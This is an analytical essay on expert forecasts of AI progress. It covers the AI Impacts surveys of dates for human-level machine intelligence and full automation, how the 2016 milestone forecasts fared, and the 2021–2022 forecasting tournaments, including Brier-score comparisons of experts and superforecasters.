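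Some of these dates are more reasonable than they look because of how the tasks are worded. The theorem task, the 2045 milestone, requires a system to decide what to prove as well as prove it, and to do so "routinely and autonomously", so one spectacular proof of a theorem chosen by a mathematician would not be enough. The last task, the 2050 milestone, is easier in one respect, because the system gets a list of famous problems and could meet the milestone with a single lucky success.

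### When machines will do everything

The surveys also asked when HLMI would arrive and when labour would be fully automated, meaning machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The table shows the date by which each had a 50% chance of happening in the combined forecasts. The HLMI dates and both 2024 figures are from Portfolio, and the earlier dates for occupations are from Grace and colleagues.

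| Survey | HLMI | Years until HLMI | Every occupation | Gap between the two dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 56 years |

(Grace and colleagues later recalculated the 2022 date for HLMI as 2060, after small changes to their code and their cleaning of the data.)

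Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, noted that the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had become about eight years shorter since 2016. Six years of that reduction came from the passage of time, since the wait would have fallen from 45 years to 39 even if researchers had kept their forecast at 2061. Changes in researchers' opinions therefore account for two years at most.

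Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, the predicted date moved 12 or 13 years earlier, depending on which version of the 2022 figure one uses. The 2024 respondents moved it another five years earlier. Most of the shift since 2016 therefore happened within about two and a half years.

Respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025 in the 2016 survey, by 2029 in the 2022 survey and by 2027 in the 2023 survey. Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, the 10% date moved two years later, even though the 50% date moved 14 years earlier. The later 10% date is less surprising given that the original date was only two years away by 2023.

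AI Impacts questioned a new sample each time, so the forecast dates could have moved because different people replied. For *Forecasting AI progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues resurveyed people from the 2016 survey in late 2019 and also invited researchers who had not taken part before. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, and the newcomers' views were similar to those of the 2016 respondents. The definition was slightly easier to meet than the AI Impacts one, since machines only had to do "every or almost every" task that people can do.

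The 2019 result fits with the flat period between 2016 and 2022. It is less useful for deciding whether individuals had changed their minds, because few people answered twice and changes in opposite directions could cancel out. It also predates the jump in 2023. Checking whether individuals changed their minds then would require asking the people who answered in the summer of 2022 again. The best evidence so far that opinion really changed is that authors from the two original conferences gave about the same answers in 2023 as everyone else in the sample.

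### A large change in the distant date, a small one in the near dates

Within 14 months, researchers' forecast for when machines can do everything moved more than a decade earlier, but their forecasts for most particular tasks hardly changed. AI Impacts asked about 39 tasks in 2023, 32 of which it had also asked about in 2022. The expected date moved earlier for 21 of those 32 and later for 11, and the average change was one year.

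Some of this is to be expected, because a task that is five years away can't move 13 years closer. AI Impacts also kept every task from 2016, even if its own staff thought AI had already achieved it, and the forecasts for such tasks had little room to move closer. School history essays, for instance, were still on the list in October 2023, almost a year after pupils began using ChatGPT to write them.

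A few individual predictions changed a lot. Among respondents who named years, and with the most extreme answers left out, the predicted date when machines could fully replace AI researchers moved about 22 years earlier. The date for a novel or story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list moved about six years earlier. The date for working out the laws of a virtual world moved three and a half years later, though that change could be chance. This pattern makes some sense if the new language models had mainly convinced people that AI could do more of the work of writers and researchers.

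Alternatively, the HLMI date may reflect a general feeling about how fast AI is moving, which changes more easily than a judgement about one task. Someone who tries ChatGPT for the first time may feel that everything is closer without being able to say why AI should win a poker championship or assemble LEGO sooner. If so, the task dates are better evidence for a near-term forecast, because they changed less from one survey to the next and can be checked much sooner.

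### Tasks and occupations

The two questions set the same standard for machines, one for every task (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI) and the other for every occupation. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, or one complicated task, then every occupation can be automated once HLMI exists. The predicted date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for HLMI, but in the 2024 survey it was 56 years later.

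AI Impacts randomly assigned the two questions to different people, so no single researcher necessarily contradicted herself. But random assignment also means that the two groups should have held about the same opinions. If they did, the difference in their answers came from the questions.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the gap is so large, but they suggest several explanations. One is that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. People answering the question about occupations may have allowed for wars, bans or economic collapse. This might account for a few years, but it could account for 56 years only if researchers expected an extraordinary amount of disruption.

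A more promising explanation is that some respondents read the question about occupations as one about deployment. Both questions include an instruction to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, but respondents can easily forget this when thinking about surgeons. Automating a surgeon's job in practice means changing hospitals, insurance and the law, which people don't think of when they read "accomplish every task". They may also have assumed that occupations include physical work but that tasks are done at a computer.

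The order of the questions may have made a difference too. Before dating the automation of all occupations, respondents dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job that they expected to be among the last to go. By that point they had a difficult case in mind. The people asked about HLMI had only an abstract definition. Most of us find a project takes longer once we list its steps, and the same may be true of replacing every worker. (The most popular category for the last job was "computer and mathematical" occupations, with 91 answers, ahead of healthcare workers and managers. The researchers seem to have had a high opinion of how hard their own work is to automate.)

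AI Impacts could test these explanations fairly easily. It could ask some respondents to name the hardest task they can think of before they answer the HLMI question, and see whether the date moves towards 2098. It could also ask some of them whether their answer about occupations was the year machines could do the work or the year employers would use them.

Until then, neither date deserves much confidence, and a headline that uses only 2042 omits the later date. The gap is smaller for the near-term forecasts, but still serious. In 2023 the group asked about tasks gave a 10% chance by 2027, while the group asked about occupations gave the same chance by 2037. The earlier date would justify urgent preparation over the next few years, and the later one would allow another decade.

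The forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. In 2023, respondents asked for a year gave a combined 50% date for HLMI 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities gave one 34 years away. The published date of 2047 lies between the two. Even the later date was three years closer than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years, so the direction of change doesn't depend on the form of the question. The surveys are therefore better evidence of researchers' growing optimism about the speed of progress than of how many years remain.

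### What would follow

AI Impacts also asked what would happen once HLMI existed. One question described the argument for an "intelligence explosion": if AI systems do nearly all research and development, each improvement in AI speeds up the next, and technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent thought this argument was about as likely as not (41 to 60%) to be broadly correct.

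Two other questions asked what would happen within two years and within 30 years of HLMI. The median respondent gave explosive technological progress a 20% chance within two years and an 80% chance within 30. For AI vastly better than people at every task, the median answers were 10% and 60%. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median researcher did not expect a rapid acceleration but took the possibility seriously.

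The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, finds the 10% absurd. He argues that if a machine built completely differently from a human can do literally everything better, it will not be only slightly better, so the chance of AI being vastly better should be close to 100% on the first day.

HLMI arrives when machines overtake people at the last remaining task. They may be only slightly better at that task at first, even if they have been far better at chess for decades, so some delay before they are "vastly better at every task" is reasonable if that includes the last one. It is harder to explain why the delay should nearly always be more than two years, when AI would already be better than any human researcher at improving AI. The respondents may have pictured something less capable than the definition describes, such as a very good assistant.

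If so, this also affects the HLMI dates. A researcher who pictures a very good assistant will give an earlier date than one who pictures a machine that can also rewire a house, perform surgery and run a laboratory. This difference could explain part of the gap between the dates for tasks and occupations, because it is harder to underestimate what an occupation involves.

The median answers about an intelligence explosion were the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023, except for one, which rose from 50% to 60% between the first two surveys. None of them changed between 2022 and 2023, despite the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. By contrast, the predicted date for HLMI moved 14 years closer between 2016 and 2023.

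These questions matter for the near term only if HLMI arrives soon. The 2023 forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, and the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive progress within two years after HLMI. Multiplying the two suggests about a 2% chance of an explosion by that route by the end of the decade. This estimate is crude, because it combines an average with a median, and the people who expect HLMI soon may also be the ones who expect an explosion. It also leaves out the possibility that AI research speeds up sharply before machines can do everything else. An AI system could design a better one without being able to do physical work such as installing wiring. Of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed, 20 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

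## How the researchers' dated milestones have fared

The first AI Impacts list has 32 tasks, each with a date by which researchers gave it a 50% chance of being feasible. By the summer of 2026, 20 of those dates had passed. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) gives the median forecast for each task. The medians range from three years, for beating the best human players at new levels of the video game Angry Birds, to 43 years, for routinely proving theorems that top mathematics journals would publish.

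The table covers ten tasks, eight from 2016 and two that AI Impacts added in 2023. Grace and colleagues show most of the 2023 medians only on a chart, so the 2023 column lists the limits they give in the text.

| Task | 2016 median | 2023 median | What happened | Does it meet the wording? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2033 or sooner | The program Pluribus beat professionals in July 2019 | Probably, though it never played in the tournament |
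| Win at least half of games against the best StarCraft II players, from a video of the screen | 2022 | 2033 or sooner | DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players in October 2019 | Not fully |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | 2022 | 2033 or sooner | Robots have folded laundry in demonstrations, but slowly | No |
| Write readable Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | 2033 or sooner | OpenAI's Codex did this in 2021 | Yes |
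| Write a school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | 2033 or sooner | ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023 | Probably, since GPT-4 |
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2027 | 2033 or sooner | An AI-generated song topped a US country download chart in November 2025 | Unclear |
| Write a novel or story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list | 2049 | 2033 or sooner | No well-known case | Not yet |
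| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 2033 or sooner | DeepSeek reported a score above the best student's in November 2025 | Yes, outside the official contest |
| Build a website that takes payments | Not asked | 2028 or sooner | Coding tools on sale by 2025 build such sites | Probably |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | Not asked | 2050 | OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 | Unconfirmed |

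If "about right" means within two years, three of the ten median dates were too late (simple Python, the essay and the Putnam competition) and two were too early (StarCraft and laundry). The date for poker was about right, and those for the song and the payment site probably were too. The date given in 2016 for the novel is still decades away, and the forecast for the open problem can't be scored until mathematicians have judged the result. The dates that were too late were all for tasks involving text, code or symbols, while those that were too early were for a robot task and a fast video game.

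Most of these ten tasks have well-known outcomes, so they are not a random sample. Companies publish their successes but don't announce continued shortcomings, such as robots still being slow at folding shirts. The table therefore probably makes the researchers look more pessimistic than the full list would.

### The full list in 2023

*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey* (2023), a blog post by a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, graded all 32 tasks in February 2023. Its author judged that 10 had happened, with a plausible range of 7 to 15, and that the surveyed researchers had expected about 9. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the same forecasts after the release of ChatGPT and found that the experts had got the overall pace "just right".

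The forecasts look more accurate in total than individually. By the post's count, eight tasks had passed the typical respondent's 50% date and AI had achieved four of them, about what you would expect if the medians were accurate. The four overdue tasks were StarCraft, Angry Birds, laundry, and beating novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of practice. AI had achieved six tasks years ahead of their dates, including transcribing speech in a noisy room, writing simple Python and answering open-ended factual questions. The researchers had been too optimistic about games and robots and too pessimistic about language, and the errors roughly cancelled out.

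The researchers' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. When the author scored altered forecasts against the same outcomes, making every predicted wait 1.5 times longer gave 0.26, and making it 1.5 times shorter gave 0.29. Assigning the predicted dates to the tasks at random gave 0.31, so the researchers seem to have known something about which tasks would be achieved first.

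This is weak evidence because few of the dates had passed and each came from only a few respondents. In 2016, only 24 respondents gave a date for the StarCraft task, and only 27 gave one for the bestselling novel.

### Games and robots

Three years after the survey, Pluribus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, beat professional players at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the form of poker played at most big tournaments. The median forecast was 3.6 years. Pluribus has never won the World Series, but the milestone was only to play well enough to win it. Even the best player in the world loses that tournament most years, because a single bad hand can knock a player out.

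Whether the StarCraft milestone was met is harder to judge. AlphaStar ranked far above any earlier program, three years before the median forecast of 2022. But it received data about the units from the game itself, whereas the survey specified a video of the screen, and ranking above 99.8% of players doesn't show that it could win half its games against the very best. The Rethink Priorities post now lists the milestone as unmet, after an edit that changed its verdict.

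The same problem affects the task of outperforming professional game testers on all Atari games, which had a median forecast of 2025. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual benchmark. But Atari's console had several hundred games, and the post didn't count the task as met.

The laundry forecast is a clearer miss. The median forecast in 2016 was 2022, but Asterisk listed folding laundry among the tasks that AI still couldn't do in 2023. In October 2024 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot taking clothes from a dryer and folding them into a stack. The robot was an impressive advance on earlier ones, but it worked more slowly than a person, and the survey's milestone requires folding as quickly and neatly as a shop assistant.

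### Code, essays and songs

The Python task asks a system to write a sorting program, given a specification of what counts as a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted by quicksort, a standard method. Codex could do this about three years before 2024, the median forecast. Its training data contained a great many copies of quicksort, an advantage that the researchers may not have anticipated but that the task's wording allows.

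People disagreed more about whether ChatGPT could write a good school essay. Asterisk counted the task as done in 2022, but the Rethink Priorities post did not. Its author cited a teacher who gave two of ChatGPT's history essays 9 out of 20 or less. A commenter replied by citing a philosophy professor who had called a student's ChatGPT essay the best in his class. The author thought the student had probably done some of the work. A reader then had ChatGPT write about whaling and the industrial revolution, the survey's example, and sent the result to a friend who teaches history. She gave it 5 out of 9, a strong pass but not a high grade. The author replied that he thought GPT-4 would qualify, though he hadn't looked closely. Whether ChatGPT or GPT-4 was the first to qualify, the survey's 2026 median was at least two and a half years too late.

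The later surveys didn't clear up such cases, because the old tasks stayed on the list. A commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey* complained that respondents in the summer of 2022 had put several tasks five years away, and that ChatGPT could do them within months. Of 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys. The dates could move later without researchers becoming more pessimistic, because respondents answer in years from the present. A task due in 2020 can't keep that date in a survey held in 2023, even if everyone agrees that a machine can already do it. By 2023, the dates predicted in 2016 for poker, Angry Birds, StarCraft and laundry had all passed.

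Two of the most distant dates, those for the Putnam competition and the bestselling novel, instead moved much earlier, from about 2050 to 2033 or sooner. The new Putnam date was clearly more accurate, but still too late.

The predicted date for the pop song depends heavily on how the question was asked. In 2016, respondents asked when a hit would become 50% likely gave a median answer of ten years. Those asked for the probability of a hit within ten years gave a median of only 27.5%. The combined date of 2027 averages these two quite different predictions.

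The outcome is nearly as hard to determine. "Walk My Walk", by an AI-generated act called Breaking Rust, topped the country download chart, but that took far fewer sales than a Top 40 hit needs. The song might still have been good enough to reach the Top 40 under a famous singer's name, since chart success depends on promotion and fame as well as the music. The survey question is about the music.

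This difficulty is worse for bestselling fiction. A celebrity's poor novel can make the list while an unknown author's excellent one sells 400 copies. A novelist might also use AI for most of a book and tell nobody. A bestseller acknowledged to be written by AI would settle the question, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that AI couldn't write it.

The payment site milestone is easier to judge and has probably been met. By 2025 several companies were selling tools that turn a written description into a working website, usually with an outside firm such as Stripe handling the card payments. Since the survey asks for a secure site built without help, a fair test would give several tools the same specifications, let them work unaided, and have a security expert attack the results. Without such a test, the evidence doesn't support a firmer conclusion.

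### An unsolved problem in mathematics

The largest forecasting error on a settled task is for the Putnam competition, an annual exam for North American undergraduates. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student scored 90. The problems had been public for almost a year, and the model could make and check many attempts at each. Even so, it is hard to argue that AI still lacked the ability, and the median forecast in 2016 was for 25 years later.

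The task that AI Impacts added in 2023 goes well beyond exams, requiring a system to solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, "without more input from humans". The median forecast in 2023 was 2050. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives a median of about 2054 for the December 2024 survey.

The median date for a machine solving a famous open mathematical problem moved about four years later, while the median for HLMI moved five years earlier, to 2042. By these medians, machines will do every task better than people 12 years before one of them solves such a problem. The forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, since the best human mathematicians have also failed at most of these problems, but many machines better than any mathematician would presumably solve at least one fairly soon.

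Less than two years after that survey, OpenAI said that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Engineers use the Navier–Stokes equations to describe how fluids such as water and air move. The prize problem is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time.

On 24 October 2026, Todd wrote that AI "seems to have solved" the problem, but that nobody had formally validated the result and that doing so could take several years. The Clay Mathematics Institute awards its prize only after a solution has appeared in a suitable publication, at least two years have passed since then, and mathematicians generally accept it. Even if the result is correct, it could hardly win the prize before late 2028. Specialists might reach a firm opinion much sooner, which would be enough to judge a forecast.

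On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts by the same unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. The others need human readers, and OpenAI warned that they could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). If a specialist needed a week for each manuscript, reading all of them would take one person about 14 years. The Lean proofs shorten the job, but someone still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the original problem.

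Solving a long-standing problem other than Navier–Stokes might also meet the milestone, because the survey gives the Millennium problems only as examples. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI describes the conjecture as a problem that had stumped mathematicians for decades, and Noga Alon of Princeton called it "arguably the best known problem" in its field. This result could count as meeting the milestone, though a strict judge could require a problem as famous as Navier–Stokes.

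The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, announced in July, is easier to check than a long proof. The conjecture says that a certain kind of polynomial function can always be undone by another polynomial function. One function of that kind that sends two different points to the same place is enough to refute it, and anyone with algebra software can check whether a proposed function does this.

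For any of these results, a judge would also have to decide whether the model had "more input from humans". Outsiders mostly rely on the companies' accounts of how many attempts they made, who chose the problem and whether anyone steered the work. The reported proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in November would be particularly hard to accept on this point, because people supplied its initial strategies.

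The milestone is therefore unconfirmed, though the case that it has been met is strong enough that 2054 already looks much too late. Todd, whose forecasts were more optimistic than most, had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027. He says he expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea.

The median forecast for the related task of routinely proving publishable theorems was 2059 in 2016 and 2045 in 2023. Hundreds of manuscripts in one release certainly look routine. Solving several hundred open problems would be an extraordinary achievement, but it could still fall short of this milestone because the system also has to choose what to prove, and open problems are ones that somebody has already posed.

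### Feasible or done

All these verdicts rest on public demonstrations, but a task counts as feasible once a leading laboratory could build a system for it within a year. The Rethink Priorities post therefore allows an extra year. In February 2023, six and a half years after the survey, it graded forecasts for the first five and a half. If a laboratory could have started building a system by the end of that period, the result should have been public by the time of grading.

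This method assumes that laboratories attempt everything they can do, which they plainly don't. Angry Birds is the best example. The median forecast of 2019 looks obviously wrong, but no leading laboratory is known to have put serious effort into the game. DeepMind could perhaps have mastered it within a year of AlphaStar. If so, the researchers' forecast might have been right, or nearly right, but nobody could tell. The post's author accepts that his method probably counts too few tasks as feasible.

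The definition also has no limit on running costs. A system that needed $50,000 of computing to write one school essay would pass, as long as a laboratory could build it. HLMI does have a cost limit, so completing every task on the list would not amount to HLMI, even if the list covered all human work.

Some of the tasks require a subjective judgment, and the survey doesn't say who should make it. One task is to handle telephone banking "without annoying customers more than humans", and another is to explain a computer's moves in a way that "feels concise and complete to a layman". Two careful graders could easily disagree about whether AI has done either.

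Such disagreements can noticeably change the score. The typical respondent gave the essay a 10% chance within two years and a 50% chance within seven, and the post rounds this down to 10% at the time of grading. The squared error is therefore 0.01 if the essay counts as unmet and 0.81 if it counts as met. Across 32 tasks, counting it as met worsens the researchers' Brier score by 0.025, about as much as making every forecast 1.2 times sooner. The verdict on StarCraft doesn't affect the score, because the post treats that forecast as 50%, which gives a squared error of 0.25 either way.

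The post's author suggests asking what AI will have done by a given date, which would be easier to grade. The laundry milestone, for example, could be graded immediately. But a researcher who correctly judged that a machine could master Angry Birds by 2019 would be marked wrong because no laboratory put in the effort to build one.

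## The 2021 and 2022 forecasting tournaments and their results

A forecasting tournament avoids many arguments about grading because the organisers choose the test, the date and the rules before anyone answers. Participants also usually earn money for accuracy, unlike survey respondents.

Forecasting questions with fixed rules can still lead to disputes. In August 2023, researchers reported that GPT-4 had scored 84.3% on MATH, a benchmark of high-school mathematics contest problems, when it could run code. Commenters on Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) disagreed about whether this result counted towards forecasts of the best score on MATH. The original question barred calculators because a computer can solve some contest problems by trying a thousand possible answers. A later copy may have left out this restriction.

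The best-informed people may also be unable to take part. One participant in both tournaments said he skipped a question because he had known GPT-4's score for months before the public did. Another commenter thought he should have used what he knew, since the purpose was to get accurate forecasts. A third replied that people who test unreleased models have promised to keep the results secret.

### The 2021 forecasts

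Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned the first tournament in August 2021. Forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays for accuracy, predicted the best scores on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The hardest was MATH, on which the best score at the time was 6.9%. MMLU has multiple-choice questions from exams at high-school to postgraduate level. The other two tested whether a system could recognise actions in video clips and classify small images altered to fool it.

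| Benchmark | Central forecast for June 2022 | Best score by June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the ranges that the forecasters had considered 90% likely. They had thought a score above 20% on MATH extremely unlikely, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence. Their MATH forecast for June 2025 was 52%, so AI had almost reached that level three years early. Only the score on altered images was lower than they expected. Steinhardt found it somewhat worrying that resistance to altered images, a safety property, was improving more slowly than raw ability.

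The forecasters had some reason to expect slow progress on MATH. The team that created the benchmark had found that scores rose very slowly as models grew, and thought that substantial progress would need better algorithms. One person told the team that the problems were so far beyond AI that the dataset was pointless. But scores on new benchmarks had jumped before. On LAMBADA, an earlier language benchmark, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A forecaster who knew this might still have chosen 13% as the most likely score on MATH, but should have given a sudden jump more than a tiny chance.

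The size of the error in the MATH forecast depended on the release date of one model. Minerva raised the best score from about 7% to 50.3% on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline. If its developers had released it a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high instead of far too low. A benchmark score on one date is therefore a noisy measure of whether forecasters understood the pace of progress, and forecasts for several dates are more informative.

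Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters hadn't tried very hard. The prize for each benchmark was $5,000, spread over four years and 60 to 70 people, or about $20 per forecast. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range forecasters could enter. But he had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and a particular interest in AI, whose software had no such limit. They forecast the best MATH score for 2026 and gave only about a one-in-four chance that it would be higher than the score actually reached in 2022.

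The software may have made more difference on MMLU. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, later guessed that without the limit his range would have had a 40% chance of including the MMLU result. He thought it 90% likely that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Low pay and awkward software could explain part of the error on MMLU, but little of the error on MATH.

Steinhardt's own expectations had been lower still. When the forecasts came in, he was surprised that anyone expected more than 50% on MATH by 2025. He suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher would have been even further off, since he considered himself more optimistic about progress than most of his colleagues. This is plausible but hard to check, because he knew of no researchers who had registered predictions. In his 2022 talk *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, he asked what people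 should and shouldn't conclude from the result.

### Better forecasts a year later

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, along with his reasons. By that date the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. These were at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts, so both were close to what he expected. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, did slightly better.

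The Hypermind forecasters again underestimated progress on MMLU. Their central forecast was 72.5%, and the real score was far above their range. Steinhardt had noticed the problem in advance because he estimated that combining the methods of two existing models would already give 74.2%. One participant suspected that Hypermind encouraged low forecasts by showing the current score next to the question, since less-informed people would stay close to it.

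Because Steinhardt had published his reasons, he could also check whether he had been right by luck. Most of the improvements he had listed for MATH did happen. But he forgot that bigger models would also learn from more data, which lowered his forecast, and that the next record might come from a model with less specialised mathematical training than Minerva, which raised it. These mistakes partly cancelled out, so his forecast was somewhat more accurate than the reasoning behind it.

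Steinhardt also changed his mind about experts. In 2022 he had thought they underestimated progress even more than professional forecasters did, but that impression came mostly from hallway conversations. A year later he had formal predictions from AI experts in the second tournament, and he judged them better than the superforecasters' predictions. He thinks experts who agree to register forecasts may be better forecasters than those who don't, and that experts may also take more care over a formal prediction, even for a small reward.

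### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the second tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks. The institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views about threats to humanity could persuade one another, and whether people who forecast the near term accurately had distinctive views about the distant future.

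Ordinary tournaments work poorly for such questions. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, point out that feedback on accuracy comes slowly and that good early signs of a long-run outcome are hard to find. The institute therefore paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what other participants would forecast. Organisers can score predictions about other participants' forecasts straight away, even when those forecasts concern 2100.

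There were four stages. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers later merged superforecaster groups with expert groups, so that each side heard the other's arguments before making new forecasts.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views, despite four months of debate and a financial incentive to persuade. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) suggested practical reasons. One remembered spending 90 minutes on a single forecast and often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time he had forgotten the details. He had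 about a dozen teammates, mostly identified only by anonymous usernames. Another participant thought written comment threads were a bad format for changing anyone's mind on such complicated subjects.

Debate can also make a forecast worse. Participants predicted the cost of the most expensive AI training run in 2030. According to a reader who examined the answers for the blog Planned Obsolescence, the experts began with much higher figures than the superforecasters and lowered them after discussion. Both groups ended up at roughly $100 million to $180 million. Planned Obsolescence expected the largest run to cost more than $1 billion by 2025. If that is right, the experts' initial forecasts would be more accurate than their final ones.

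The experts were not a typical sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism community, where concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often (51%, compared with 19% of the superforecasters), so those who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject.

Some questions also had few AI specialists answering them. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, counts five for the question about Nick Bostrom affirming AGI and nine for a question about the date of advanced AI. The experts' 9% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2030 is therefore the median of five answers, and it would be unwise to treat it as the opinion of the field.

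### Four outcomes in AI

By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Some of the largest surprises came from progress in AI. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. One of the benchmarks, QuALITY, tests whether a system can answer questions about long passages of text.

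| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Some participants knew about the earlier failures, and one wrote that Steinhardt's results were a warning "to not underestimate future progress", but the groups still underestimated it. In the first stage, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, though Minerva reached 50.3% at about the time they were answering. They later raised their forecasts. The experts may have done better at first only because they had heard of Minerva in time.

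The olympiad forecast shows how scoring treats a surprise. The participants gave a range of years for the first gold medal, but one can treat the forecast as a yes-or-no question about whether AI would win gold by July 2025. It did, so the outcome is 1 and the Brier scores are:

AI experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84

Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95

The experts did better than the superforecasters, but both groups scored far worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50%. Other forecasters also underestimated how fast AI would improve. In the summer of 2022, after AI scores jumped on the MATH benchmark, Metaculus users moved their forecast for an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad from ten years away to seven, which was still about four years too late.

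None of the experts' three benchmark forecasts was a bad miss by itself. For a benchmark, the percentage is presumably the chance the group gave to a score at least as high as the real one. If so, by the experts' forecast, an MMLU score at least that high should occur a quarter of the time. The superforecasters' forecasts are harder to excuse, because they gave less than 10% to two of the three results.

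All four outcomes were on the high side, which is more telling. If the questions had been independent, this would have happened to a well-calibrated group only about one time in sixteen. But they all depended on language models getting better at exams and reading, so the four outcomes are closer to one or two pieces of evidence. They are still good evidence that both groups, especially the superforecasters, underestimated how fast language models would improve at tests between 2022 and 2025.

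These four outcomes are much weaker evidence that forecasters underestimate AI in general, because none of them involved robots, resistance to deliberate tricks, or the use of AI at work. Open Philanthropy describes a July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus that found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected too much progress. MATH and MMLU were probably more important than many of those questions, but the earlier result is a reason not to assume that every AI forecast is too low. The error also didn't last, as the median forecasts in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* were close to the real scores on most benchmarks.

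### All 38 questions

Experts had an advantage on the AI questions, but across all the questions, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference small enough to be chance.

The Brier score helps to explain how one group can do worse on unexpected events and still match the other overall. If AI had not won olympiad gold, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005 and the experts 0.0074, putting the superforecasters ahead by about 0.007. Because the superforecasters gave 2.3% to an event that did happen, they fell behind by 0.12. They would make up this gap if both groups gave the same forecasts on about 17 other questions about events that did not happen. Many of the tournament's questions were about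 unlikely events that did not occur, such as the use of biological or nuclear weapons.

Both groups clearly knew more than the public. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put a typical member of the public at about the third percentile.

But the individual participants failed to beat either of the institute's mechanical rules, predicting no change and extrapolating the trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events or quantities that change slowly. For example, predicting "no war" every year is usually right. The rules' success on such questions doesn't make them good guides to AI benchmarks. In August 2021, the no-change rule would have predicted 6.9% on MATH for the following June, even further off than the forecasters' 12.7%.

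The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, because one person's excessive optimism tends to offset another's excessive caution. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat trend extrapolation. Taking the median can't correct a mistake that nearly everyone makes, and on the four AI outcomes most participants were wrong in the same direction.

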